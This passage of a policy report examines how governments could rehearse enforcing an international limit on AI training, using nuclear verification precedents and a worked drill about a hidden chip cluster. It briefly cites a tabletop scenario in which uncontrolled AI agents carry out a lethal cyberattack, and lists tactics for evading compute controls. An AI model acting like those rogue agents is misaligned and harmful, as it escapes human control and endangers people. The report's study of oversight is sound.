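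A workshop in Vienna gave 25 diplomats, military experts and policymakers practice in negotiating how to verify nuclear warheads. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) also considers what happens when an agreement breaks down. The INF Treaty, which banned land-based intermediate-range missiles, collapsed in 2019 after the United States and Russia accused each other of violations that their joint commission could not resolve. Mayhew and colleagues advise governments to raise such concerns early and, where possible, in confidence, because positions can become fixed once an accusation is public.

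Under a compute limit, confidential talks would have to follow a temporary halt, because the training run might otherwise finish before the talks did. Officials could practise that sequence, including the awkward step of asking a government to stop a run without publicly accusing it of anything.

### How long it takes to find a country in breach

Countries that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material to the IAEA and let inspectors check it. Under the agency's statute, inspectors report any breach to the director general, who informs the 35-country Board of Governors. The Board calls on the offender to remedy the breach and reports it to the UN Security Council. The Board can find a breach by majority vote and no country has a veto, but the statute sets no deadline.

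An opposition group revealed Iran's secret enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002. The count in the table starts in June 2003, when the director general first reported that Iran had failed to meet its obligations.

| Date | Step | Days since the first report |
|---|---|---|
| 6 June 2003 | The director general reports Iran's failures | 0 |
| 24 September 2005 | The Board finds Iran in non-compliance | 841 |
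| 4 February 2006 | The Board votes to report Iran to the Security Council | 974 |
| 23 December 2006 | The Security Council imposes its first sanctions | 1,296 |

Much of this delay was deliberate. In October 2003 Britain, France and Germany persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment, and the Board held back a formal finding while they negotiated. It made the finding in September 2005, the month after Iran resumed converting uranium into the form that centrifuges use. The delay therefore had some benefit, and governments could tolerate it because a working enrichment plant takes years to build. By contrast, a violator with 100,000 chips could have completed 44 training runs of 29 days each before the first sanctions were imposed.

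The second finding also took years. Samples that inspectors took at an undeclared site in Tehran in early 2019 turned out to contain particles of processed uranium. In June 2020 the Board passed a resolution calling on Iran to cooperate. Almost five years later, on 12 June 2025, the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions, but again put off reporting the matter to the Security Council. Israel began bombing Iran the next day. The UN sanctions later returned through the snapback, which did not depend on the Board's finding.

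The Board can move faster. In 2025 it voted only 12 days after the director general circulated a comprehensive report on Iran. On 25 February 1993 it told North Korea to admit inspectors to two suspected sites. North Korea refused, and on 1 April the Board found it in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council. This took 35 days, which is quick by diplomatic standards but would have been too slow for the 29-day run. In May the Security Council asked North Korea to reconsider its position but did not impose sanctions.

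The long delays in Iran's case occurred mostly because governments disagreed about what to do or preferred to negotiate. The consensus rule in MIRI's draft would make such disagreements even harder to overcome.

Governments may have rehearsed decisions of this kind in secret, and American legislators have played through a response to an attack on Taiwan. An international body would find this harder because its exercises need volunteers, and few countries would volunteer to play the offender or to show rivals in advance how they would vote. If the suspect were an invented country, organisers could still measure how long inspectors take to turn their data into a report and how long delegates wait for instructions from their capitals. The vote would be less informative, because governments risk nothing by condemning an invented country.

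## Has permission to start ever depended on passing an exercise?

A country that does badly in an IAEA exercise can keep its reactors running. In 1980, the United States made an emergency exercise a condition for running a new reactor at full power. The US Department of Energy also reviews emergency drills before it lets some of its own nuclear sites restart. The treaty banning nuclear tests requires inspectors to be ready on the day it takes effect, but it doesn't require anyone to wait if they aren't.

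### Reactor licences after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Until then, a company could get a licence without an emergency plan for the area outside the plant, according to *Emergency Preparedness*, a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. That December, President Carter put the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) in charge of coordinating such plans.

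Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1980 rule, an applicant had to submit state and local emergency plans along with its own. The commission then decided whether there was "reasonable assurance" that adequate protective measures "can and will" be taken. The applicant also had to hold a full-scale exercise in the year before it received its full-power licence. An exercise is better evidence for "can" than for "will". It may show that the police are able to close a road, but not that their chief would send them.

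Most governments cooperated. GAO (1984) found that by August 1984, state and local authorities had developed and tested plans for all 54 sites with operating plants.

In 1982 the NRC tried to keep exercise results out of its licensing hearings, where opponents of a plant can present evidence and question witnesses. Wald explained in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that a plant would still need a satisfactory exercise before it got its licence, but the NRC would judge the exercise without a hearing. The NRC's reason was that an exercise is most informative shortly before a plant opens, and a hearing at that point could leave a finished reactor idle.

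The federal appeals court in Washington struck the change down on 25 May 1984, over one judge's dissent. It held that the exercises were material to the licensing decision, so the NRC had to hold a hearing on the results if somebody asked for one, according to ELR's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1984). Wald, writing for the majority, accepted that the NRC could limit such hearings to fundamental defects in a plan and ignore minor mishaps during an exercise. This seems a sensible compromise, since every large exercise produces mishaps.

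### The Shoreham exercise

The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) built the Shoreham plant in Suffolk County, east of New York City. In 1983 the county concluded that nobody could evacuate the area safely and refused to take part in emergency planning. New York State also refused. A federal appeals court confirmed that the county was within its rights in *Citizens for an Orderly Energy Policy v. Suffolk County* (1987, reported in ELR).

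LILCO therefore wrote a plan in which its own employees would do much of the work of the police and local officials, such as directing traffic. In 1985 an NRC licensing board ruled that the company had no legal authority to do this over the objections of the state and the county. The NRC asked FEMA to hold an exercise anyway.

Roberts (1986) pointed out in a White House memo, *Shoreham Nuclear Plant*, that local officials typically join these exercises. Suffolk County instead passed a law making it a crime to simulate its officials' roles in such a test without its permission. A federal judge blocked the law a few days before the exercise, which went ahead on 13 February 1986. FEMA's *Post Exercise Assessment* (1986) lists LILCO's emergency organisation, a school district, the Coast Guard and the Red Cross among the participants, and names New York State and Suffolk County as absent.

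FEMA evaluated what it had seen but declined to make a finding on the plan. According to GAO, FEMA believed it could make one only if the state and local governments took part or LILCO gained the legal authority to carry out the whole plan. Later that year the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ruled that it still had to consider a plan that a utility had prepared without government help.

The opponents then used the right to a hearing that the 1984 ruling had secured. In December 1987 a licensing board decided that the exercise had been too narrow to satisfy the rule of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In February 1988 the board found that the exercise had revealed "fundamental flaws", mainly in communications and training. The NRC defined such flaws as deficiencies that rule out a finding of reasonable assurance. By then almost two years had passed since the exercise. The NRC had meanwhile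 relaxed its time limit to allow an exercise up to two years before the licence, but LILCO would soon have needed a new exercise even if it had won.

LILCO held a second exercise in June 1988, and this time FEMA made a favourable finding. The NRC had changed its rules in 1987 to let it presume that state and local officials would do their best in a real emergency and generally follow the utility's plan. It later removed the state and the county from the case for failing to hand over evidence, so there was never a full hearing on the second exercise. The NRC granted the full-power licence in April 1989.

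Shoreham's licence came six weeks after LILCO had agreed to sell the plant to a state agency for one dollar, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #74*. The company had spent 22 years and more than 5 billion dollars on the plant, which never operated commercially. Westfair Online puts the cost of dismantling it at about 186 million dollars, while the Union of Concerned Scientists puts it at nearly a billion.

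### What an absent party can block

The state and the county did not legally prevent the licence, but they helped delay it for three years after the first exercise. New York also regulated LILCO's electricity prices, so it could offer increases if the company gave up the plant. At the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire, where neighbouring Massachusetts refused to join the planning, the NRC granted a full-power licence in 1990 and the reactor went into service. So a party whose cooperation is needed can delay a licence by refusing to take part, and may end the project if it has other leverage over the applicant.

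The same tactic could keep AI training from resuming. Suppose an agreement allowed training to resume only after all its members had passed a joint enforcement exercise. A government that was behind in AI and wanted the halt to last could stay away. If its absence counted as a failure, that government would have a veto. If the organisers used stand-ins, they would learn little about what the absent government would do.

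The NRC's presumption was reasonable for a reactor accident, because a county would be very unlikely to leave its residents exposed to radiation over a political dispute. The same presumption would be much riskier for sanctions, because a government that refuses to practise freezing a violator's accounts may well refuse to freeze them. A better rule would let the other members hold the exercise without the absent government, and allow resumption only if they could stop a violation without its help. This would remove the absent government's veto unless it controlled something essential, such as the site of the training run.

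### How the Energy Department restarts its own sites

The U.S. Department of Energy owns weapons plants, laboratories and waste sites, and private contractors operate most of them. From 2010 to 2024, the department's Order 425.1D, *Verification of Readiness to Start Up or Restart Nuclear Facilities* (2010), governed restarts at these sites. The department had to conduct a full review if one of its officials had ordered a shutdown for safety reasons. A site that had only stood idle needed a more flexible assessment, normally after six months idle for the most hazardous category and twelve months for the next.

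In a full review, the contractor first reviewed itself and certified in writing that it was ready. A team from the department then checked whether it was. The team's senior members could not normally come from offices directly responsible for the work, and nobody could review their own work. The team examined 17 requirements, including trained staff, safety documents, a programme of emergency drills and the competence of the department's own supervisors. Members could record any disagreement with the team's report.

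The contractor had to fix the team's "pre-start findings" before the restart, but "post-start findings" could wait if there was an approved plan for correcting them. After a safety shutdown, the official who authorised the restart had to be at a level comparable to the one who had ordered the shutdown.

The department used this procedure at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a repository for radioactive waste 2,150 feet underground in a New Mexico salt formation. In February 2014 a truck caught fire there. Nine days later a waste drum burst and released radioactive material, and a little of it escaped to the surface. Waste disposal stopped for almost three years.

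The department first planned to restart in March 2016. GAO's *Nuclear Waste* (2016) reports that the schedule allowed no extra time for known risks and had less than a 1% chance of succeeding. The restart slipped by almost nine months, which added about $64 million to the cost. An internal assessment in May 2015 had found that pressure to meet the deadline was contributing to poor safety practices. Governments that announced a date for resuming AI training could put similar pressure on the officials preparing for the test.

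NS Energy reported that the contractor's own review in October 2016 identified seven problems to fix before the restart, some of them in emergency notification and evacuation. A U.S. Department of Energy team, which had observed emergency exercises in June, August and October, arrived in November and watched further drills. The department's *Operational Readiness Review for the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (2016) lists the team's 21 pre-start findings and reports that the site failed to meet 5 of 24 objectives, including the one for emergency management. The emergency notification system needed improvement, and medically trained staff were not always present when people worked underground. Workers were still parking vehicles on the wrong side of the tunnels, contrary to the evacuation plan, even though the contractor's review had pointed this out.

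The contractor had certified that it was ready, but outsiders found 21 reasons it should not start. This is good evidence for having a second team.

Another 18 items were open from earlier reviews, so the site had 39 to close. The U.S. Department of Energy authorised the restart on 23 December, three weeks after the team finished its fieldwork, and workers placed the first waste underground on 4 January 2017, according to World Nuclear News' *First waste emplaced as WIPP reopens*. That was fast, given the earlier trouble with deadlines, but some of the items were small and others were just approvals the site still needed.

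One of those approvals had to come from the state's regulator, the New Mexico Environment Department, which had investigated the accidents and describes its part in *NM Environment Department to Ensure Safe Reopening at WIPP* (2017). This outside check was valuable because the Energy Department owned the site, chose the reviewers and wanted the repository open. The Energy Department's reviewers did show some independence by criticising its headquarters for leaving many corrective actions from the accident investigations unfinished, though they let the restart go ahead before those actions were complete.

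The U.S. Department of Energy has since loosened the procedure. It replaced Order 425.1D with *Verification of Readiness to Startup or Restart Nuclear Facilities* (2024), and replaced that in August 2026 with *Verification of Readiness to Startup or Restart Hazard Category 1 and 2* (2026). Under the new order, either the department or the contractor conducts a single review. A long shutdown now means 24 months for both of the most hazardous categories. After a shutdown that long, the contractor can review itself and approve its own restart. A department official must still approve the restart if the department ordered the shutdown for safety reasons.

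The NRC is similarly moving toward letting plant operators run its mock attacks. Both changes came years after the events that prompted the stricter rules. The parties to an AI agreement should therefore write the reviewers' independence into the agreement itself, so that no single government could remove it by revising an internal order.

### The test-ban treaty's readiness rule

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions. Article IV requires that, when the treaty enters into force, its verification system "shall be capable of meeting the verification requirements of this Treaty". Nobody has the power under the treaty to delay its start if the system is not ready, though the requirement resembles a readiness test. The treaty enters into force 180 days after 44 named countries have ratified it. Some, including the United States and China, have not,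 so the treaty's organisation, the CTBTO, has had three decades to prepare.

The CTBTO can see every day how well its monitoring stations work, because they already operate. It cannot carry out real on-site inspections until the treaty is in force, so it has to rely on exercises. It held large field exercises in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014. Open Nuclear Network's *Federica Petrucci Co-Authored a CTBTO Research Fellowship Paper* summarises a comparison of the two, which recommended improving logistics and data integration.

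Sri Lanka was supposed to host the third integrated field exercise in 2025, according to CTBTO's *Sri Lanka to host next on-site inspection integrated field exercise in 2025*. In January of that year, its officials were still preparing and expected the event to bring in over 10 million euros (Sri Lanka's Ministry of Defence, *Sri Lanka to Host Prominent International Nuclear-Test-Ban Exercise*, 2025). The exercise never took place there, and in November CTBTO (2025) announced that Namibia would host it in 2026. CTBTO (2026) describes the Namibian exercise as the first since 2014, so inspectors went twelve years without a full rehearsal. If resuming AI training depended on an exercise like this, losing one host could delay resumption by a year.

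The Namibian exercise began on 10 October 2026 and was due to end on 20 November. Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) reports that it involved about 250 experts, including external evaluators, and 150 tonnes of equipment. The inspectors had to enter the country through Walvis Bay and set up a base in a nearby town, according to CTBTO's *On-Site Inspection Integrated Field Exercise 2026 (IFE26)*. Hartman's *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo* (2026) reports that they then searched about 900 square kilometres for sites the organisers had planted. Planted sites make an exercise easier to score, and invented bank accounts would do the same for a sanctions exercise.

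The exercise could not test the decision to inspect, because a real inspection would need approval from the treaty's Executive Council, which will not exist until the treaty enters into force.

### Comparing the three precedents

| | Reactor licence | Energy Department restart (Order 425.1D) | Test-ban treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard? | The NRC, with FEMA for off-site plans | The department | The treaty, in general terms |
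| Who judges? | FEMA advises, and the NRC decides after a hearing if somebody requests one | A department team reports, and usually a department official decides | Evaluators assess exercises, but nobody has to certify readiness |
| What does failure cost? | No full-power licence until the company fixes the flaws | No restart until the contractor fixes the pre-start findings | No legal consequence for the treaty's start |
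| Does readiness expire? | Yes, after one year before the licence (later two), with regular exercises afterwards | Yes, after a long shutdown | No |

Only the reactor rule made a successful exercise a separate legal condition for starting. In the Energy Department's reviews, drills were one of 17 requirements, and a weak performance led to a list of things to fix. The department's approach would suit AI enforcement fairly well, because an exercise will probably reveal some faults that should stop resumption and many that should not. For example, if nobody had the authority to order a shutdown, that would have to be fixed before training resumed, whereas an outdated telephone number that delayed officials by ten minutes could be corrected afterwards.

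The result of an AI test would probably need to expire sooner than that of a reactor exercise. The 29-day run in the earlier example would take only a third as long a year later. Suppose a coalition shows that it can stop such a run 12 days after it begins, with 17 days to spare. Between nine and ten months later, the run would take only 12 days, and the coalition would have no margin even if its officials were as quick as before. If the result stayed valid for two years, as under the later reactor rule, it would still be valid more than a year after the coalition had lost the ability to stop the run before it finished.

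Any right to challenge the result would need a similarly short deadline. The Shoreham board took almost two years to rule on the first exercise. If an AI coalition waited that long, the conditions it was tested under would no longer exist by the time of the ruling. If critics had 30 days to file objections and an independent panel had another 30 to decide, the coalition could still use the result for more than seven months.

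## What have AI crisis exercises tested, and how would an enforcement exercise be run?

Officials and researchers have practised for AI emergencies since at least 2024, mostly by talking through an invented cyberattack for a few hours. As of December 2026, no known exercise has tested the response to a breach of a compute limit. The existing exercises do suggest where such a response would get stuck, and emergency planners and armed forces have established methods for running more demanding exercises.

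### What senior officials found difficult

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three tabletop exercises that RAND Europe, a research institute, ran in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a cabinet and talked through their decisions in a scenario. Criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks, and the government had publicly backed and funded its developer. In the second of two turns, an equally capable model appeared with few safeguards and with weights that anyone could download, so pressuring FlowGPT's developer could no longer achieve much.

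The officials spent time debating whether they were facing a national crisis, because nobody had agreed beforehand on what would count as one. They had no independent way to assess the model and depended on what its developer chose to tell them. They also found international negotiation too slow to help during the crisis.

A compute limit would remove some of the first difficulty because it would give officials a number to check. Officials would still depend on the developer unless inspectors could count the operations themselves. Politics might be a greater obstacle. Acting against FlowGPT's developer meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company, and a government that had subsidised a national AI company would be similarly reluctant to report it for breaking the limit.

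RAND's American researchers have run many more sessions in their "Day After" series. Girven, who works on the series, counted 52 sessions and nine scenarios by October 2025, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of sessions. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do any intellectual task as well as a human. A session lasts two hours and needs no preparation. Ten to 16 participants usually play the president's senior security advisers, and notetakers record what they argue about and what they wish they had.

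*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four sessions whose scenario began with a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems. The attack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. A week later, the participants learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried it out. Their preferred response depended almost entirely on the culprit. They wanted to prepare for a wider conflict if China had attacked, but they needed China's help quickly if a rogue AI had, and they could hardly do both. They therefore looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised.

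When inspectors enforcing a compute limit find a hidden training run, they may not know for days whether a company, a government or a thief is behind it. A temporary halt at the site is reasonable in all three cases, but sanctions require knowing who is responsible.

The participants also wanted a list of systems to disconnect and doubted whether the United States could shut down many of them in a coordinated way. Only 17 of the 50 people in the four sessions were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts. Their doubts are worth taking seriously, but the sessions provide little evidence of how well the responsible agencies would perform.

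Another scenario, run in six sessions, concerned time pressure. In it, China announced a 200-billion-dollar programme to build AGI within a year, and then an American company said it already had AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants had to judge whether such technical claims were true. Those who expected the first country with AGI to gain a lasting advantage favoured an aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. If officials are likely to skip normal procedures when they feel rushed, it would be better to give them a fast, lawful one in advance.

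In April 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran a simulation for people attending a conference in Washington. Its *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes the scenario, which began with ambiguous intelligence about an AI company that might have lost control of a system, followed by signs that China might have built AGI. Some participants played American agencies and others played foreign governments, including China's. One participant, Peter Huang, concluded that the United States had "no plan, no manual" for such events. This was one person's impression, though RAND's participants also complained about the lack of a plan.

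### Gaps in the exercises so far

These exercises are good at finding gaps, and they usually produce a list of things that participants wanted. For a scenario about biological risks, for instance, *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) lists better monitoring of how AI capabilities spread, early warning of outbreaks and stronger intelligence. But participants in a two-hour discussion do not sign a real order or wait for a bank to apply it, so the exercises do not measure response times.

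Governments have organised some exercises themselves. In June 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency held one at Microsoft's offices in Virginia. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) describes it as the first of its kind. The agency did not disclose the scenario. According to SecurityWeek, it planned to turn the lessons into a playbook and test that in a second exercise. An enforcement programme could copy that sequence. In the spring of 2025 Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a full-day exercise with a think tank, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), according to CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*.

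Exercises run by governments in 2026 are harder to find. The British government's AI Security Institute helped develop the three European sessions. In July, Britain's Government Office for Science published five AI scenarios for testing whether policies would hold up, according to *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (Aldane, 2026). Officials would still have to build an exercise around these scenarios.

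AI companies have also been preparing for a crisis. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have been working through what the public and politicians might do after a catastrophe involving AI. OpenAI said its teams discuss a range of scenarios and do not treat them as inevitable. Much of the planning concerns how to educate members of Congress. For enforcement, it would be more useful to know how quickly a company's engineers can stop a training run when a government orders it.

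In *Reflections from an AI Futures TTX*, a player mentions a game in which an unusually worried and competent US government led an international agreement to pause AI. This may be the nearest thing to a moratorium exercise, but reaching an agreement is a different task from responding when somebody breaks it.

ControlAI, a campaign group, has proposed a treaty that would impose a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models and let independent national regulators shut down training runs. A critic red-teamed the proposal on paper, looking for ways it could be defeated in China. Local officials might shield a company that brought their region growth and prestige. The critic had seen something similar with air pollution, when officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions until the central government sent its own inspectors. A company might also train several models, each below the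 limit, and merge them into a much stronger one. Nobody tested these scenarios in a timed exercise, but an opposing team could use them in one.

Technical research leaves the same gap. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) examines whether chip tracking, on-site inspections and export controls are technically feasible. It deliberately excludes the legal, commercial and sovereignty disputes that would make up most of an enforcement exercise.

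### Borrowing a method

The US government's standard guidance for exercises is the Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP), which FEMA publishes and which cities, hospitals and federal agencies use. Organisers start by writing measurable objectives, such as "the duty official signs a halt order within 12 hours" rather than "improve coordination".

They then write a scenario and a timed list of events, called injects. An inject might be a phone call from an angry minister or a new satellite image. Controllers deliver the injects and keep the exercise on course, while evaluators record what the participants do. Keeping these jobs separate makes sense because a controller who wrote a confusing message might blame the participants for misunderstanding it.

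Afterwards the participants discuss what happened while they still remember it, and the evaluators write an after-action report. An improvement plan lists each fault, who must fix it, and the deadline. A later exercise checks whether the faults were fixed.

To use HSEEP to decide whether training can resume, governments would need exercise organisers to write down numeric criteria before anyone takes part. HSEEP is meant for agencies that want to improve, and it encourages them to treat a tabletop exercise as blame-free. Its evaluators choose among four ratings, from "performed without challenges" to "unable to be performed". An official who took 20 hours to sign an order might get a rating of "some challenges" from a friendly evaluator.

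### From a discussion to a surprise

HSEEP recommends building up from discussions to operations, and an enforcement programme could do so in four stages.

A tabletop exercise would come first because it is cheap. It could improve on existing ones by using the real documents. When an official says that the government would halt the run, the facilitator would ask for the statute, the draft order and the name of the person who would sign it. Participants would discover any missing legal power within an afternoon.

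The second stage is a war game, in which opposing teams make moves that change the scenario. One team plays the violator and tries to finish the training run. It can hire lawyers, bribe a local official, split the work between two sites or stop answering calls. The British defence ministry's 2017 wargaming handbook puts the players' decisions at the centre of a game, so the organisers cannot fix the whole course of events in advance and need umpires to decide what each move achieves. The umpires can calculate the run's progress by formula, but they have to judge whether a court would suspend an order.

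Finding a good opposing team may be difficult, since few people know both AI training and sanctions law. In November 2025, George Mason University's National Security Institute had an AI system play the opposing state in an Arctic crisis game, with NATO defence attachés as the participants. The institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) presents the game as a test of whether such a system could behave credibly. An AI opponent would let organisers repeat a game dozens of times with small changes. But it could mislead officials if it were more predictable than a real government, so experienced humans should play the violator at least some of the time.

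In the third stage, a timed live drill, staff would carry out the real procedures. A data centre would run a harmless training job on a few hundred chips, and its engineers would have to stop it when a realistic order arrived. Government lawyers would prepare the court papers, and banks would screen invented accounts. All participants would know the date in advance. A live drill is much more expensive than a discussion, so officials should first fix the faults found in the cheaper stages.

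The last stage repeats the drill without notice. The organisers could choose a date by lot within a three-month period and tell only a few people, including someone at the data centre who can stop the exercise if it endangers real customers. Every message should carry a code word marking it as part of the drill. The organisers should also tell other governments that a drill will take place in that period, because a foreign intelligence service might otherwise mistake the preparations for a real move against a data centre.

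### A worked example: 20,000 undeclared chips

The following scenario is an illustration, and all its times and pass marks are invented.

In the exercise, an agreement allows large training runs only at declared sites, and its members are considering whether to raise the limit. An operator in one member state has hidden 20,000 H100-equivalents in a warehouse. The operator wants to use 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model, ten times the cap in MIRI's draft agreement.

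At 40% of peak speed, the run would take about two weeks. The organisers plan for a faster rate of 10¹⁵ useful operations a second on each chip, which shortens it to 139 hours. Monitors notice the warehouse 96 hours after the run begins, so 43 hours remain. The organisers give officials 36 hours to stop the run and confirm that it has stopped, which leaves a seven-hour margin. Under MIRI's draft, the suspected country could take all 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint.

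Officials begin with a folder of prepared documents: a temporary halt order with blanks for the site and the time, a sanctions entry for the operator's parent company, a list of duty officers, and visas for a team of inspectors. The organisers have planted one fault in the sanctions entry. A subsidiary that pays the operator's bills changed its name a month ago, and the entry still lists the old name.

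| Hour | What officials learn | What they have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A warehouse with no declared chips has drawn 30 megawatts for four days | Who leads the response, and whom to wake |
| 2 | The register shows that the parent company once owned 20,000 chips and reported them scrapped | Whether to send inspectors |
| 5 | The operator says it is mining cryptocurrency, and an ally's intelligence agency estimates at most 6,000 AI chips | Whether the evidence justifies a temporary halt |
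| 9 | The host government says the site answers questions for AI customers and is merely late in registering | Whether to press for a halt over the host's objection |
| 15 | The operator asks a court to suspend the order | How much evidence to show the judge |
| 20 | The power company refuses to disconnect the site because a hospital uses the same line | How else to stop the chips |
| 27 | A witness reports that a van left with storage drives at hour 19 | Whether stopping the chips is still enough |

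The urgency depends on the number of chips. If the ally's estimate of 6,000 is right, the run needs more than 19 days and officials can wait for the inspectors, but if the register's larger number is right, waiting could be a serious mistake. The electricity use suggests the larger number, because 6,000 chips of this kind would need only about 9 megawatts, though cryptocurrency machines could be using the rest.

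The controllers have two further pieces of useful evidence, which they hand over only if somebody asks. Internet records show almost no traffic in or out of the warehouse. A site serving customers would exchange data with them all day, so the host government's explanation is probably wrong, although a mine would also need little traffic. A detailed power record shows short dips at regular intervals. Chips in a large training run often pause together while the system saves a copy of the model, whereas a mine draws power steadily. Officials who request both records could have a fairly strong case by hour 10.

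The host country's police have to carry out the halt. The controllers let the host government agree to it at hour 12 if officials have shown it the power record. Otherwise, the government agrees only when inspectors reach the site at hour 26. A host that never agrees would suit the war game better, because no written order could then stop the run and the teams would have to consider sanctions or force.

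The van matters because the drives might contain a copy of the weights. By hour 19 the run has been going for 115 hours and is 83% complete, so somebody with that copy and another 2,000 chips could finish it in about ten days.

Organisers can make later versions harder by moving the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) distinguishes a hidden cluster inside a known AI data centre from a standalone one. At a large data centre, an extra 30 megawatts might look like ordinary growth, and the first report might come from an employee instead of the power company.

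### Scoring the exercise

The example's pass marks are derived from the 36 hours. As in the Energy Department's restart reviews, only serious faults stop resumption. In the example, they stop it until officials pass a repeat of the exercise.

| What evaluators measure | Pass mark | If officials miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Time until a duty officer in every agency answers the alert | 30 minutes | Repair within 30 days |
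| Time until an authorised official signs the temporary halt | 12 hours | No resumption |
| Quality of the evidence file | Two of three retired judges would uphold the halt | No resumption |
| Time until the chips stop | 24 hours | No resumption |
| Time until inspectors confirm the stop and trace any copies of the weights | 36 hours | No resumption |
| Share of the violator's money that banks freeze | 90% within 24 hours | Repair within 60 days |
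| Innocent customers whose accounts banks freeze | At most 10, all released within a day | Repair within 60 days |

The money counts for less than the chips here because the operator owns its chips. If the violator rented chips by the hour, the organisers could reasonably give the money more weight than the chips.

Suppose that the officials sign the order at hour 10 and stop the chips at hour 22, but trace the drives only at hour 39, three hours after the last time limit. They should still fail the exercise, even though the chips stopped long before hour 43, the earliest the run could have finished. The seven-hour margin allows for mistakes in the estimate of the chips' speed, and a pass mark would soon have no effect if it could be relaxed after the exercise.

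It would also be wrong to average the scores, because a perfect asset freeze would not make up for an invalid halt order.

Evaluators should come from outside the participating agencies and work from timestamped records, such as the signed order and the data centre's logs. For the live drills, they could publish a timeline within two weeks, omitting the names of sanctions targets. The after-action report would explain each delay. If the halt took 20 hours because the minister was asleep and the deputy had no authority, the fix is a new delegation of authority, which a lawyer can check in an hour. If the cause was instead a disagreement among officials about the power record, they need training and another exercise.

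The organisers should change the evidence when they repeat the exercise. Otherwise, officials who remember that dips in the power record identified the violator would ask for that record immediately and finish faster without having become better at judging evidence.

### Testing restraint

A team could pass everything so far by shutting down every site that monitors reported, so the organisers prepare a second version in which the alarm is false. The first five hours are identical, but the parent company really did scrap its chips and the warehouse is a cryptocurrency mine. The power record shows no dips, and inspectors find no AI chips.

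The officials do not know which version they are playing. If they order a temporary halt at hour 10, the evaluators look at what happens afterward and should not count the halt itself as a failure, since the evidence at that point might justify it and the mine would lose only some income.

| False-alarm measure | Pass mark | If officials miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Time from the inspectors' report until officials lift the halt | 6 hours | No resumption |
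| Public accusations, published sanctions or damaged equipment | None | No resumption |
| Time until the operator learns how to claim compensation | 2 days | Repair within 60 days |

Lifting a halt can be difficult because the officials who ordered it may want one more check, and nobody gets into trouble for leaving it in force over a weekend. A deadline creates some pressure to lift it.

Many of the drills, perhaps half or more, should be false alarms, since most alarms outside the drills would probably be false too. If every exercise contained a genuine violation, officials would learn to trust the first report and might order a drastic response to a clerical error. Too many false alarms would teach them to dismiss reports, so the organisers should choose at random which drills contain a violation, so that no one can predict it.

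### What the United States and China could practise together

The United States and China have the most advanced AI and would have the most to gain from a joint exercise, but no such exercise is publicly known. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) points out that the dialogue and incident channel they agreed on in September 2026 have no enforcement or verification mechanism. In mid-November the two governments were still developing the channel, according to *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (EconoTimes, 2026).

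A first joint drill could test only that channel. One side would send a question about an invented data centre, and both would record how long the answer takes. There is reason to expect long delays. Chinese officials refused to take American calls about a suspected spy balloon in February 2023. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) quotes Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, who says that nobody in the Chinese system will talk to Washington until the top leadership has settled on a response, "which may take days if not longer". The run in the example above would be over by then. If the drill confirmed such delays, the two governments could agree on a short list of factual questions that a duty officer may answer alone, such as whether a site is on the register.

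After that, they could play the warehouse scenario with the site in an invented third country, so neither side would have to defend itself. Technical staff from both sides could check whether they drew the same conclusion from the same power record. They could also practise admitting inspectors, confirming a stop and withdrawing a mistaken complaint.

A more useful and more delicate exercise would put the invented site in China one month and in the United States the next, so that each government would be the accuser once and the suspect once. A government that demanded access for inspectors within an hour would have to grant it just as quickly when the site was on its own territory, which should discourage unreasonable demands.

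Each side would withhold a lot of information. American officials would not want to reveal how their satellites and agents find hidden chips, and Chinese officials would protect their own sources. Both would hide their sanctions lists, plans for sabotage or military action, and network weaknesses. Companies would protect their model weights, training methods and customer data.

Governments could handle much of this by splitting the exercise between a joint room and separate national rooms. In the joint room, officials would exchange only what a real agreement would require, which could be very little. Under a proposal in War on the Rocks, for example, a jointly run technical office would receive narrowly defined records of chip use and compare them with chip inventories. If something looked wrong, the office would ask for managed access, which lets inspectors see only what they need to settle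 the question. Each government would decide about intelligence, sanctions and force in its own room, and national evaluators would score those decisions in private.

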